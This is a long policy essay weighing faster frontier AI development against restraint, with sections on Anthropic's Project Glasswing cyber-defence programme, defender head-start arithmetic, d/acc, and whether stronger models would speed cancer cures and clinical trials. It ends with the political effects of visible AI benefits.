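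Anthropic also wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and mainly proposes tighter export controls on computer chips and better protection against the theft of models. UnHerd calls this approach "Obstruct China", as opposed to "Accelerate America", and observes that officials who worry more about losing control of AI tend to prefer it. Someone can therefore accept everything Lehane says about the Chinese Communist Party and still support safety duties for American companies.

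### Project Glasswing

The clearest real example of defenders getting a capability first is in cybersecurity. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to release the model to the public, and instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic argued in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that such abilities would soon spread to developers who might be less careful, and that defenders should find and fix the flaws in their software before then. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

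In a progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them, or nearly so.

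Repairs were much slower. Maintainers had fixed 75 (14 per cent) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The figure makes progress look worse than it was, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and much of that time remained. But Anthropic acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. The main constraint had become checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them. Even so, in June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

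### How much of the gain came from the model

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. The research group combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

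Epoch was less sure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model, though it may also have searched harder the second time.

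Epoch concluded that Mythos was probably comparable to an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at it. Mythos improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered, both of which save defenders time.

The evidence of a jump in capability is clearest for exploiting flaws, which complicates the argument that defence needs the strongest model. Defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, though exploiting a flaw helps them confirm that it is real. Part of Project Glasswing's success also probably came from money and organisation, which would have helped with an older model too.

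### Speed and restraint

Anthropic drew both conclusions from its own model, Mythos Preview. It kept the model from the public and wrote in the same announcement that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) made a broader case for staying ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, warning that governments could soon use AI to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale or change the balance of power between countries.

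After a year of removing AI rules, Trump administration officials began considering new ones. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that developers should release future models only after the models had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). In a news report reposted by SarkariForms, Neil Chilson, an AI policy analyst, objected that this "would upend President Trump's current pro-growth AI policy". The White House settled on a voluntary scheme in June. Sources at the leading companies told Axios, for *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), that they wanted to work with the government to get defensive tools to defenders more quickly. Julian Gewirtz, a former Biden administration official, told ChinaTalk, in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*,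 that Mythos also seemed to have made the Trump administration more willing to discuss AI safety with Beijing.

Some security specialists thought people were overreacting. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called Mythos a real advance but said the response "is not substantiated by what we actually know", in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Epoch's findings are hard to reconcile with the harsher view that Mythos was only a marketing exercise, but they are compatible with Evans's point, because test scores do not measure how much damage real attackers would do.

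On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both off for everyone. It replied with the defence argument in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the ability that seemed to worry officials "is used every day by the defenders who keep systems safe". Access returned about two weeks later, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

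The episode shows how a sudden, broad restriction can take tools away from defenders. It is weaker evidence that defenders need the very latest tools, because Anthropic's main point was that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same thing. The company still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

### Faster training or earlier access

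A head start helps only if it lasts longer than the work that defenders have to do. Suppose that defenders gain a capability at time *D* and attackers gain it at time *A*. If defenders need a period *F* to find the flaws, repair them and install the repairs, the head start is long enough when

*A* − *D* > *F*

Suppose defenders get a strong model in April, attackers get an equally good one in October, and the repairs take four months. The defenders finish with two months to spare. If the developer had trained its model three months faster, defenders would have had it in January, but their head start would not necessarily have been longer. Attackers who were waiting to steal the model, copy its methods or use a public version would probably have got theirs three months earlier too, leaving the gap at six months. If the attacker was a hostile state building its own model on a separate schedule,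 it would still have got that model in October, and the gap would have grown to nine months.

Faster training therefore helps defence against independent rivals but does little against followers. Other measures can help against both. Giving defenders access before the public brings *D* forward without changing the pace of training. Export controls and better protection against theft delay *A*. Having more people to check and repair software would shorten *F*, which Anthropic's figures suggest is now the biggest problem.

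Existing models can do much of this work. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code without waiting for volunteers. In a passage on large organisations, the Action Plan makes a similar point about AI in general, blaming "limited and slow adoption", and not necessarily a shortage of models, for holding back AI's potential.

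The defensive case for speed depends on rivals who would keep training during a pause. Supporters of acceleration can fairly point out that nobody could have given Mythos to defenders if Anthropic had not trained it. Anthropic says the model's cyber skills result from its general ability in coding and reasoning, so a pause on general-purpose training would probably have prevented them. But this only shows that defenders should have such models before attackers do. If every developer had paused, attackers would not have had a comparable model either.

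### How long a lead lasts

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that leads in AI are too short to justify giving up safety rules. He uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop oversight to win the AI race. He says this belief depends on three assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation, and that deregulating makes a country safer on balance. He disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. The title refers to each country dropping its safeguards because the other might, which leaves both less safe.

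Events since then partly support him. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular comparison of text models and cost about 40 per cent less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, cited this as a reason for fewer rules, writing that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet". Gary Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, agrees that China is catching up but denies that American regulation is the cause. Marcus's argument seems stronger, because Washington had spent most of the previous eighteen months removing AI rules. Sacks could still argue that stricter rules would have let China catch up sooner.

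Abiri's percentages may make the gap look smaller than it is. When many models score close to the maximum on a test, a large difference in ability can appear as a small difference in scores. Epoch found similar problems with claims by several commentators that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos within weeks. Some of them had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos, and many of the tests were too easy to separate the two models. Kimi K3's general ranking is also weak evidence of its cyber skills.

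A short lead is more useful for fixing software flaws than for military competition. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Six months is twice the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, which allows time for many repairs, although many users install updates late. Repairs also remain useful after the lead has gone. Armed forces, however, may need years to test, buy and learn to use a new system, so a country six months ahead in models could easily lose that advantage during procurement. Abiri's criticism is therefore more damaging to the plan of winning first and regulating later than to Project Glasswing.

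Developers can also shorten defenders' head start themselves. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. By 12 June it had released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and was defending that model's safeguards. Those safeguards blocked many cyber tasks, so the selected partners kept some of their advantage, but their exclusive access to this class of model had lasted about two months.

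### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc partly in response to Andreessen's manifesto, as a way to favour defensive technology without speeding up everything else. *Vitalik's new article* (2025), a translated repost of one of his essays, gives the core idea as "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". "Differentiated" means that society should hurry technologies that protect people without giving anyone much power to attack or control them, and be cautious with others. *d/acc Discovery Day*, the programme for an event he helped to organise, includes pandemic prevention, computer security and tools for sorting true information from false.

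The idea has had some practical influence. Matt Clifford, who helped lead the first international AI Safety Summit, called building better defensive technology "one of the most important ideas in the world today", and the start-up incubator he co-founded set up a programme based on it, according to 80,000 Hours. Buterin also supports restraints on AI itself. Coinlive reports that his proposals include legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" that would work through industrial computer hardware.

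Mythos is a difficult case for d/acc. Anthropic improved a general-purpose model, and the model gained both offensive and defensive abilities as a result. When attack and defence depend on the same skill, nobody can speed up only one of them by choosing what to train.

They can still choose what to do with the result. Buterin's principle favours giving defenders early access, using models to rewrite old programs in safer programming languages, and screening DNA, which is of no use to an attacker. It also gives grounds to criticise how Anthropic divided its money. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and gave $4 million to open-source groups, although volunteers soon had more flaws to fix than they had time for. More maintainers would have made software safer without making any model more dangerous. The comparison between the two sums is rough, because credits cost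 Anthropic less than their face value and partners can use them for repairs too.

### If only one country holds back

The usual reply is that if one side holds back, its defenders fall behind. In testimony that Abiri quotes, Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would "hand over its power" to adversaries. He has since called for a slowdown, but the concern remains serious. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, Chinese developers would eventually be the first to surpass Mythos's abilities.

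The harm would depend on whether the developer released the model. If a company published the weights, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3, American defenders could download them on the same day as everyone else, so they would lose their head start but not fall behind. It would be worse if a hostile government kept such a model secret and used it against software that nobody else had been able to check as thoroughly. This is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone for long. It is also a reason for governments to find out what their rivals are building, as both Anthropic's submission and the Action Plan recommend.

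Some people reject the assumption that China would keep developing AI if others paused. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls it one of the biggest misunderstandings about the United States and China. Abiri adds that China already regulates its AI developers. In 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license all generative AI services, but it kept security assessments, compulsory filings about algorithms and strict controls on content. These rules show that China is willing to regulate AI, but not that it would join a pause.

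The reply is much weaker against safety testing than against a pause, because testing can be quick compared with the lead. Under its voluntary scheme, the government asks developers for up to 30 days with a new model before they give it to other trusted partners. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days. If the lead is six months, 30 days is a sixth of it and 90 days is half. A 90-day wait could therefore do real harm if it applied to banks and hospitals too, but it wouldn't delay them if they could start using the model while officials tested it.

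## Whether cures and discoveries depend on faster frontier models

Unlike defensive uses, medicine doesn't involve an attacker who might get the stronger model first. The case for faster development depends instead on how much research would gain from stronger models and how soon the results would reach patients. The heads of the leading AI companies expect large gains and expect patients to benefit soon, while many drug developers think the worst delays have little to do with a shortage of intelligence.

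### What the companies promise

Amodei gives the fullest version of the promise in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that would choose experiments, carry them out through robots or human assistants, and invent new measurement methods, rather than a better tool for analysing data.

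He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these are general techniques, like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as frequent, because the same few people tend to make them and because many could have come much earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He doubts that even powerful AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, since experiments take time and some cannot start until others finish.

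CRISPR is good evidence that a lack of cleverness sometimes holds up discoveries, because the basic facts were available for decades before researchers showed in 2012 that they could program it to cut DNA. But turning that discovery into a treatment was slow, and regulators first approved one in late 2023.

Amodei also has a personal reason for urgency. His father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time. Three or four years later the cure rate was about 95 per cent, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. Patients can die when research is delayed by a few years. But that treatment improved before today's kind of AI existed, so the story is not evidence that the next improvement needs a stronger model.

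Sam Altman made a much vaguer claim in *Abundant Intelligence* in September 2025, suggesting that ten gigawatts of computing power might let AI "figure out how to cure cancer". He wrote that the same power might instead give every student a personal tutor, and that nobody wants to choose between the two, so "let's go build". By August 2026 the world's AI data centres had an estimated 30 gigawatts, according to the publication Transformer. Nobody has devoted ten of those gigawatts to cancer, so this does not refute Altman. However, he did not explain what the computers would do with the power, which makes his suggestion hard to test.

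Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AI could help "cure all disease". Demsas (2026) points out in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* that company leaders mean different things by such promises. Hassabis means tools like AlphaFold, which could help researchers develop treatments gradually. Anthropic's Dario Amodei means a general AI so capable that it could solve almost anything. A pause on frontier training would threaten Amodei's version far more than Hassabis's.

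Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, said that two planned AI supercomputers could help make most cancers manageable within "five or eight years". Trey Ideker, who leads a federally funded cancer programme, told Fortune (2025) that AI and large datasets could make a "massive dent" in cancer in that time, but that AI would not solve it alone.

### Javorsky's reply

The most detailed rebuttal comes from Emilia Javorsky, a doctor at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 pause letter. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) agrees that AI is useful in cancer research but denies that the field is short of intelligence. She points to narrow tools that already help researchers find drug targets, predict side effects and run trials. She argues that these tools work because experts apply them to well-defined problems with good data.

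For harder problems, good data are scarce. American hospitals designed their electronic records mainly for billing. Up to 70 per cent of biomedical findings fail to replicate, Javorsky writes in a summary of the essay, so a model trained on the published literature also learns its mistakes. Animals are a poor substitute for patients, since 97 per cent of cures in mice fail in humans. She also blames incentives. Researchers used AI to discover halicin, an antibiotic, and validated it in 2020, but patients still cannot get it, which she attributes to poor profits in antibiotics. More computing power would not make antibiotics more profitable, though halicin might also have failed for scientific reasons, as most drugs do.

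Javorsky wrongly says that cancer mortality has stayed largely flat while medical knowledge has grown exponentially. According to the National Cancer Institute, American cancer death rates have fallen by about a third since the 1990s, and some once uniformly fatal cancers, including metastatic melanoma, have become manageable for many patients. Oesophageal cancer, which her father had, supports her argument better, because its five-year survival rate has risen only from about 20 per cent to 21.9 per cent in 14 years.

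The growth of medical knowledge is also an odd argument against AI. Javorsky cites an estimate that by 2020 it was doubling every 73 days, far faster than any doctor could read. If nobody can absorb the results, research may be short of intelligence after all, at least the kind that connects one finding to another. Amodei's CRISPR example is about this kind of connection.

People who work with the data disagree about how bad the shortage is. In *AI can unlock cancer's complexities — if we build the data infrastructure first*, Zhou (2026) complains that cancer immunotherapy data sit in separate laboratories in incompatible forms. Alicia Zhou runs the Cancer Research Institute, a charity that funds this research. Fidji Simo is more hopeful about cancer because decades of investment have produced large collections of genetic data, scans and patient outcomes. She thinks complex chronic diseases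 are much worse off, as Webull reports in *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*. Her company builds datasets for those diseases, so she has an interest in saying so. Both women treat better data as a condition for better AI, and neither suggests that a stronger model would make up for missing data.

### Would the money move?

Javorsky also objects to the cost of the race. She compares the $540 billion that private investors were expected to spend on building superintelligence in 2026 with the 2025 budget of the National Cancer Institute, which funds most basic cancer research in the United States. The institute's budget was $7.2 billion, or 1.3 per cent of the AI spending.

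A pause in frontier development would not move the $540 billion in AI investment to the National Cancer Institute. Taxes fund the institute, while the AI money comes from investors who expect to earn it back by selling AI. A government that wanted more cancer research could pay for it without reducing AI investment, but the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the institute's budget for fiscal 2026 by 37.3 per cent, to $4.53 billion, according to the institute's budget document.

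Venture capital fits her argument better, because the same investor may choose between a biotech company and an AI company. Javorsky writes that biotech's share of funding is at a 20-year low, but a share can fall because AI funding has grown, even if biotech receives as much as before. AI money also goes into medicine. Transformer puts spending on AI in the life sciences at more than $70 billion between 2020 and 2024, or about $14 billion a year, nearly twice the institute's budget. Some investment would probably return to biotech if the AI boom ended, but Javorsky does not estimate how much.

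### Why AlphaFold worked

Both sides use AlphaFold as an example. Amodei calls it a proof of principle but admits it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Javorsky cites it as the kind of focused system that deserves the money.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein can attach to, and therefore which drugs might affect it. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take a doctoral student years. In July 2021, DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body.

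AlphaFold relied on data that scientists had spent half a century collecting. In 1971 they founded a common archive for protein structures, now called the Protein Data Bank (Cancer Research UK, 2026). It now holds about 240,000 experimental structures, which curators check to a high standard, according to the University of Sussex's *The right questions for AI in biological research*. AlphaFold's designers therefore had a large, clean dataset in a single format. They also knew exactly what output they wanted, a three-dimensional shape.

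Researchers could check whether AlphaFold 2's predictions were right. In a regular contest, researchers predict the shapes of proteins and judges score the predictions against experimental results. The judges considered a score of 90 to be as accurate as an experiment, and AlphaFold 2 was the first system to reach it, according to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog by a professors' group.

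AI has benefited research, but unevenly. Cancer Research UK describes one laboratory's analysis, which found that AlphaFold 2 had doubled the number of proteins available to drug researchers as possible targets. Yet the professors' group notes that laboratory researchers still spend 40 per cent of their time working out structures, down from 47 per cent before AlphaFold. John Jumper, who led AlphaFold's development, says protein structures help scientists form hypotheses, which they then have to test.

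Cancer research has none of AlphaFold's advantages to the same degree. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and the right treatment might be a pill, a vaccine or a living cell. Transformer adds that measuring a tumour cell's contents kills the cell, so scientists cannot watch it evolve that way. They must also follow patients for years to find out whether a treatment lengthens their lives.

Amodei would answer that a virtual biologist could collect the missing data itself. That depends on robots as well as models. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with laboratory biology, which involves many small decisions in response to faint signals. He thinks superintelligence could make automated laboratories more realistic if the hardware also improved. Some biotech companies already use robots to test hundreds of tissue samples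 at once. Such data would also help narrow models, so companies and governments have good reason to collect it however quickly frontier models improve.

### AI-designed drugs and the melanoma vaccine

Transformer reported that no drug its maker described as AI-discovered had reached the market as of August 2026. That month, Amodei conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises.

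The lack of approvals is weaker evidence against AI than it looks. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory process. A drug that entered it in 2020 would therefore be due in about 2027 or 2028, and one designed by a 2026 model would normally arrive in the 2030s. Only about a tenth of the drugs that enter human trials succeed, so a small group of AI-designed candidates could easily all fail even if they were somewhat better than average.

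The history of drug development also gives reason for caution, because none of the many research tools introduced since 1950 has reversed the rise in costs. Teslo notes in *Clinic-in-the-Loop* that the cost of bringing a drug to market, adjusted for inflation, has roughly doubled every nine years since the 1950s. Jack Scannell, the biotechnologist who named this trend, found that it continued through the Human Genome Project and the first wave of AI drug discovery. According to Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, he often responds to excited claims about AI by pointing out that drugs cost a hundred times more to discover than in 1950, even though computers have become faster.

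The most striking recent success is a cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck. The companies announced in August 2026 that it had succeeded in a large, late-stage trial (Park, 2026, *Promising Results for mRNA Cancer Vaccine from Moderna and Merck*). Patients whose melanoma had been completely removed by surgery received either the vaccine with Keytruda, an existing immunotherapy, or Keytruda alone. Full results in October showed that adding the vaccine cut the risk of recurrence or death by 42 per cent (Steinzor, 2026, *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*).

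The manufacturer makes a different vaccine for each patient. The vaccine aims to teach the immune system to recognise protein fragments that result from mutations in the patient's tumour. Its design comes from a "deterministic machine learning bioinformatic algorithm", according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Machine Learning–Designed Individualized Neoantigen Therapy Improves Recurrence-Free Survival in Resected Melanoma* (2026). "Deterministic" means that the same data always produce the same design, whereas a chatbot's answers to the same prompt usually vary.

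AI therefore contributed to the vaccine, but frontier models did not. Development began years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as Transformer points out in criticising technology enthusiasts who said the trial showed AI discovering cancer vaccines. If every laboratory had followed the March 2023 letter, the vaccine could have gone ahead on the same schedule.

### Mathematics and physics

General frontier models have improved quickly in mathematics and physics. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that gains in these subjects and in biology had been similar to those in programming, where models had gone in four years from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies. But a model can become much better at answering biologists' questions without any treatment reaching patients sooner.

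The progress in mathematics and physics supports the companies' argument better than the medical examples do, because it comes from general-purpose frontier models. Anyone who values mathematical discovery for its own sake has a good reason to want stronger models.

Such progress is much weaker evidence about medicine. A computer can check a proof without a real-world experiment, and a model can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. Javorsky makes this distinction herself when she says that biology, unlike chess or physics, has no clean set of rules. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who expects AI to transform much else, argued in a debate with Demsas that language models are good at tasks with checkable answers and that curing cancer involves many tasks without them. Physics has this problem too when it moves from calculation to experiment, since testing a theory of new particles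 may have to wait for a bigger accelerator.

Parts of biology do involve calculation, though, and a model that is excellent at mathematics and programming could improve the software that biologists use. The former neuroscientist who wrote Transformer's article says that AI could have much improved the code from her doctoral research. Such gains would be valuable because they would make every laboratory somewhat faster, but they would amount to far less than a century of progress in a decade.

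### One drug from target to approval

Suppose a company wants to develop a new drug for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo uses osteoporosis as her main example in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. The phase 3 numbers below are hers, and the rest are rough rules of thumb for drugs in general.

| Stage | Typical time | What more intelligence could shorten |
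|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 3–6 years | Much of it, where good data exist |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1–2 years | Some, by predicting side effects and dropping bad candidates sooner |
| Phase 1: safety in a few dozen people | About 1 year | A little, mainly in choosing doses and preparing applications |
| Phase 2: first evidence of benefit in a few hundred people | About 2 years | Some, by choosing better doses and more suitable patients |
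| Phase 3: proof of benefit in 10,000–16,000 people | 3–5 years | Little, unless the drug works far better or a quicker measure replaces fractures |
| Review by the regulator | About 1 year | Some of the paperwork |

The whole process takes about 11 to 17 years. If AI eliminated the first two stages, the company would save four to eight years, but the remaining four stages would still take seven to nine. That is a large improvement for a single drug, but it is far short of what Amodei predicts for medicine as a whole, unless AI speeds up the trials too.

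*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* estimates that clinical testing also takes up most of the money, about 60 per cent of the spending on a successful drug. Investors at a16z, in *Uneven Frontiers*, expect the world to have "far more discovered drugs than it can actually develop". That would make trial capacity more important relative to discovery, which is a notable admission from a firm that has lobbied for lighter AI rules.

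### Why Amodei and Teslo disagree about trials

Amodei has always accepted that slow clinical trials are a problem. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. When a treatment works very well, approval can be quick. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two might have been enough. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that trials of AI-designed drugs might take a year.

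Teslo replied that he had confused a drug's chance of success with the time a trial takes. Osteoporosis researchers can test drugs unusually reliably in rats without ovaries, and 83.7 per cent of their phase 3 trials succeed, compared with about 57.8 per cent across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so companies have to follow thousands of people for three to five years to see enough fractures, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

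This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that a higher success rate would be enough. But Amodei's point in his 2024 essay concerned the size of a drug's effect, which is a different thing from its chance of success. The number of fractures a trial has to record is roughly

*d* = 31.4 / (ln *h*)²

Here *h* is the fracture rate on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. The formula assumes two groups of equal size, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

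Suppose 2 per cent of patients in the comparison group have a relevant fracture each year and the trial lasts three years. If the drug cuts fractures by 20 per cent, *h* is 0.8 and researchers need about 630 fractures, so they must recruit about 11,700 people, which is within the range Teslo gives. If the drug cuts fractures by 60 per cent, *h* is 0.4 and they need only about 37 fractures and 900 people. They could instead recruit 11,700 people and in principle finish in about three months, though a drug might well take longer than that to strengthen bones. Regulators would also want enough patients to reveal rare side effects.

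Much better drugs would make trials smaller and cheaper, as Amodei says. They could also make trials shorter, but only if the disease progresses quickly. Discussing the COVID-19 vaccines, Javorsky points out that the illness takes two weeks, while chronic diseases take decades. At the extreme, a trial of even a highly effective drug to slow ageing would need years to show that people who took it lived longer.

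One solution is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. If bone density predicts fractures well enough, researchers can measure density instead of waiting for fractures. Amodei and Teslo both want more surrogate endpoints and think AI could help find them. But Teslo reports that getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, mainly because companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to fund the work, and the approval process was long and unclear. A stronger model would not have removed those obstacles.

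Amodei moved some way towards this view in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that AI could "jam or overload" the drug approval system unless governments reform it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions in place of some animal tests, doses and control groups. He also wants more flexible ways to approve treatments that work unexpectedly well.

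Teslo, writing four months earlier, puts more weight on running early human trials sooner and in greater numbers. Most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from data on cells and animals, and she argues that they will not become reliable without much more data from people. She recommends the Australian system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and researchers only have to notify the regulator. In the United States, researchers usually need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as well. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian sites can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast, which is suggestive but not a careful comparison.

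The two programmes are mostly compatible, but Amodei expects AI to replace some trial evidence, while Teslo thinks AI will need more trial evidence before it can replace any. Her position seems more plausible for diseases that researchers understand poorly, since a model has little to learn from until someone has tested treatments in patients. His is more plausible for routine steps, such as predicting how the body will absorb a drug similar to many existing ones.

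The FDA's 2027 budget request includes a notification pathway for some early trials, according to RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), and the agency has asked for comments on a pilot scheme that would use AI to improve early-phase trials. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns that companies will push for smaller trials, or in some cases none, and that the FDA could pass unresolved risks to patients.

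None of these reforms requires faster frontier development. Shorter trials would also attract money that might otherwise go elsewhere. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research in which each year saved in reaching the market raised investment by an estimated 7 to 23 per cent. Trial reform is a more dependable way to address Javorsky's worry about where capital goes than hoping that AI investors will switch to medicine.

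### Where a stronger model matters

Many medical benefits need neither a new discovery nor a new model. In the MASAI trial of breast screening, AI detection software contributed to a 12 per cent reduction in cancers that appeared between screenings, according to notes that accompany Demsas's article. Nearly all breast cancer patients survive for at least five years if the cancer has not spread, compared with about a third if it has reached distant parts of the body. Yet around a quarter of American adults were behind on recommended cancer screenings in 2021. Existing software could help many of them if they had screening appointments.

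Hepatitis C is an even clearer case. Modern antiviral drugs cure about 95 per cent of the patients who take them, but two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment, according to the same notes. Cleverer research would not fix this, so hepatitis C is an exception to Amodei's claim that new medicines generally reach the people who need them once developed.

Other benefits do come from general-purpose models, but these models are already on sale and would remain so during a pause on training. The drug company Novo Nordisk has used Claude to reduce the paperwork for clinical trials. A man whose dog had cancer used ChatGPT to find the people and techniques he needed for a personalised vaccine. The vaccine extended the dog's life, though ChatGPT did not make it.

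Stronger frontier models matter most for hard problems whose answers can be checked quickly, above all in mathematics. They may also matter for the broad new techniques that Amodei hopes a virtual biologist would invent. Nobody has built such a biologist yet, so the only evidence is analogy with CRISPR and AlphaFold. But this is the part of his argument where narrow tools could not easily replace a frontier model, because an AI would need very broad knowledge to notice an overlooked fact in one field and apply it in another.

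If he is right about that, a delay at the frontier would still harm patients, even if trials are slow. A drug that a model discovers a year later will reach patients a year later, whether its trials take one year or eight. The loss shrinks only if promising drugs are already waiting for trials. Suppose companies can afford to test 100 new drugs a year and already have 150 good candidates. If a model doubled the number of candidates to 300, companies would still test only 100, so patients would gain only if the model also helped to choose better ones. Money for more trials would then help patients sooner than a stronger model would.

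## What visible benefits are expected to do to politics

A voter or senator who hears about the melanoma vaccine may become more favourable to AI as a whole, even though no frontier model designed the vaccine. People disagree about whether this will happen and what it would do to AI policy. Some expect visible benefits to build support for faster development and weaken support for rules. Others, including Amodei, think real cures, rather than promises of them, will earn the public's trust. Still others expect people who value medical AI to want rules that keep it safe.

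### How benefits could build support for speed

The expectation that benefits will feed acceleration has four steps.

1. People who approve of AI in hospitals come to approve of AI in general.
2. Hospitals, universities and patient groups that rely on AI begin to oppose laws that might disrupt it.
3. Politicians talk less about AI's risks and more about its opportunities.
4. Governments commit public money to AI, which gives them a stake in its success.

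The benefits of existing AI models could become an argument against rules for new ones. Suppose a hospital group uses a general-purpose model to draft discharge letters, and a state senator proposes requiring AI companies to submit new frontier models to outside auditors. The bill doesn't mention hospitals, and the group could keep using its current model. But if its supplier warns of higher prices and late upgrades, the group's managers might testify against the bill, and legislators would probably find them more sympathetic than an AI company.

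The AI companies have potential allies of this kind. According to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's founders told investors that the company already works with drug makers on tasks from discovery to clinical trials. But some of these customers may not be political allies. Drug companies have to test their own products for years, so they may see nothing wrong with testing AI models too.

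The first step is also doubtful, because people can like one use of AI and hate another. Demsas links to a social media post that contrasts the promise of curing cancer with the use of AI to make sexualised images of women. Someone who thinks this way could welcome better mammograms without liking chatbot companies any more than before.

The later steps have more support. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) points out that the 2025 statement on AI by the G7 group of rich democracies does not contain the word "safety", although the group's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers focused on risks. He writes that lobbying has "benefited from growing evidence of AI's profitability and tangible benefits". He also describes efforts by France, the EU, China and the United States to mobilise hundreds of billions of dollars for AI, though not all of that is public money.

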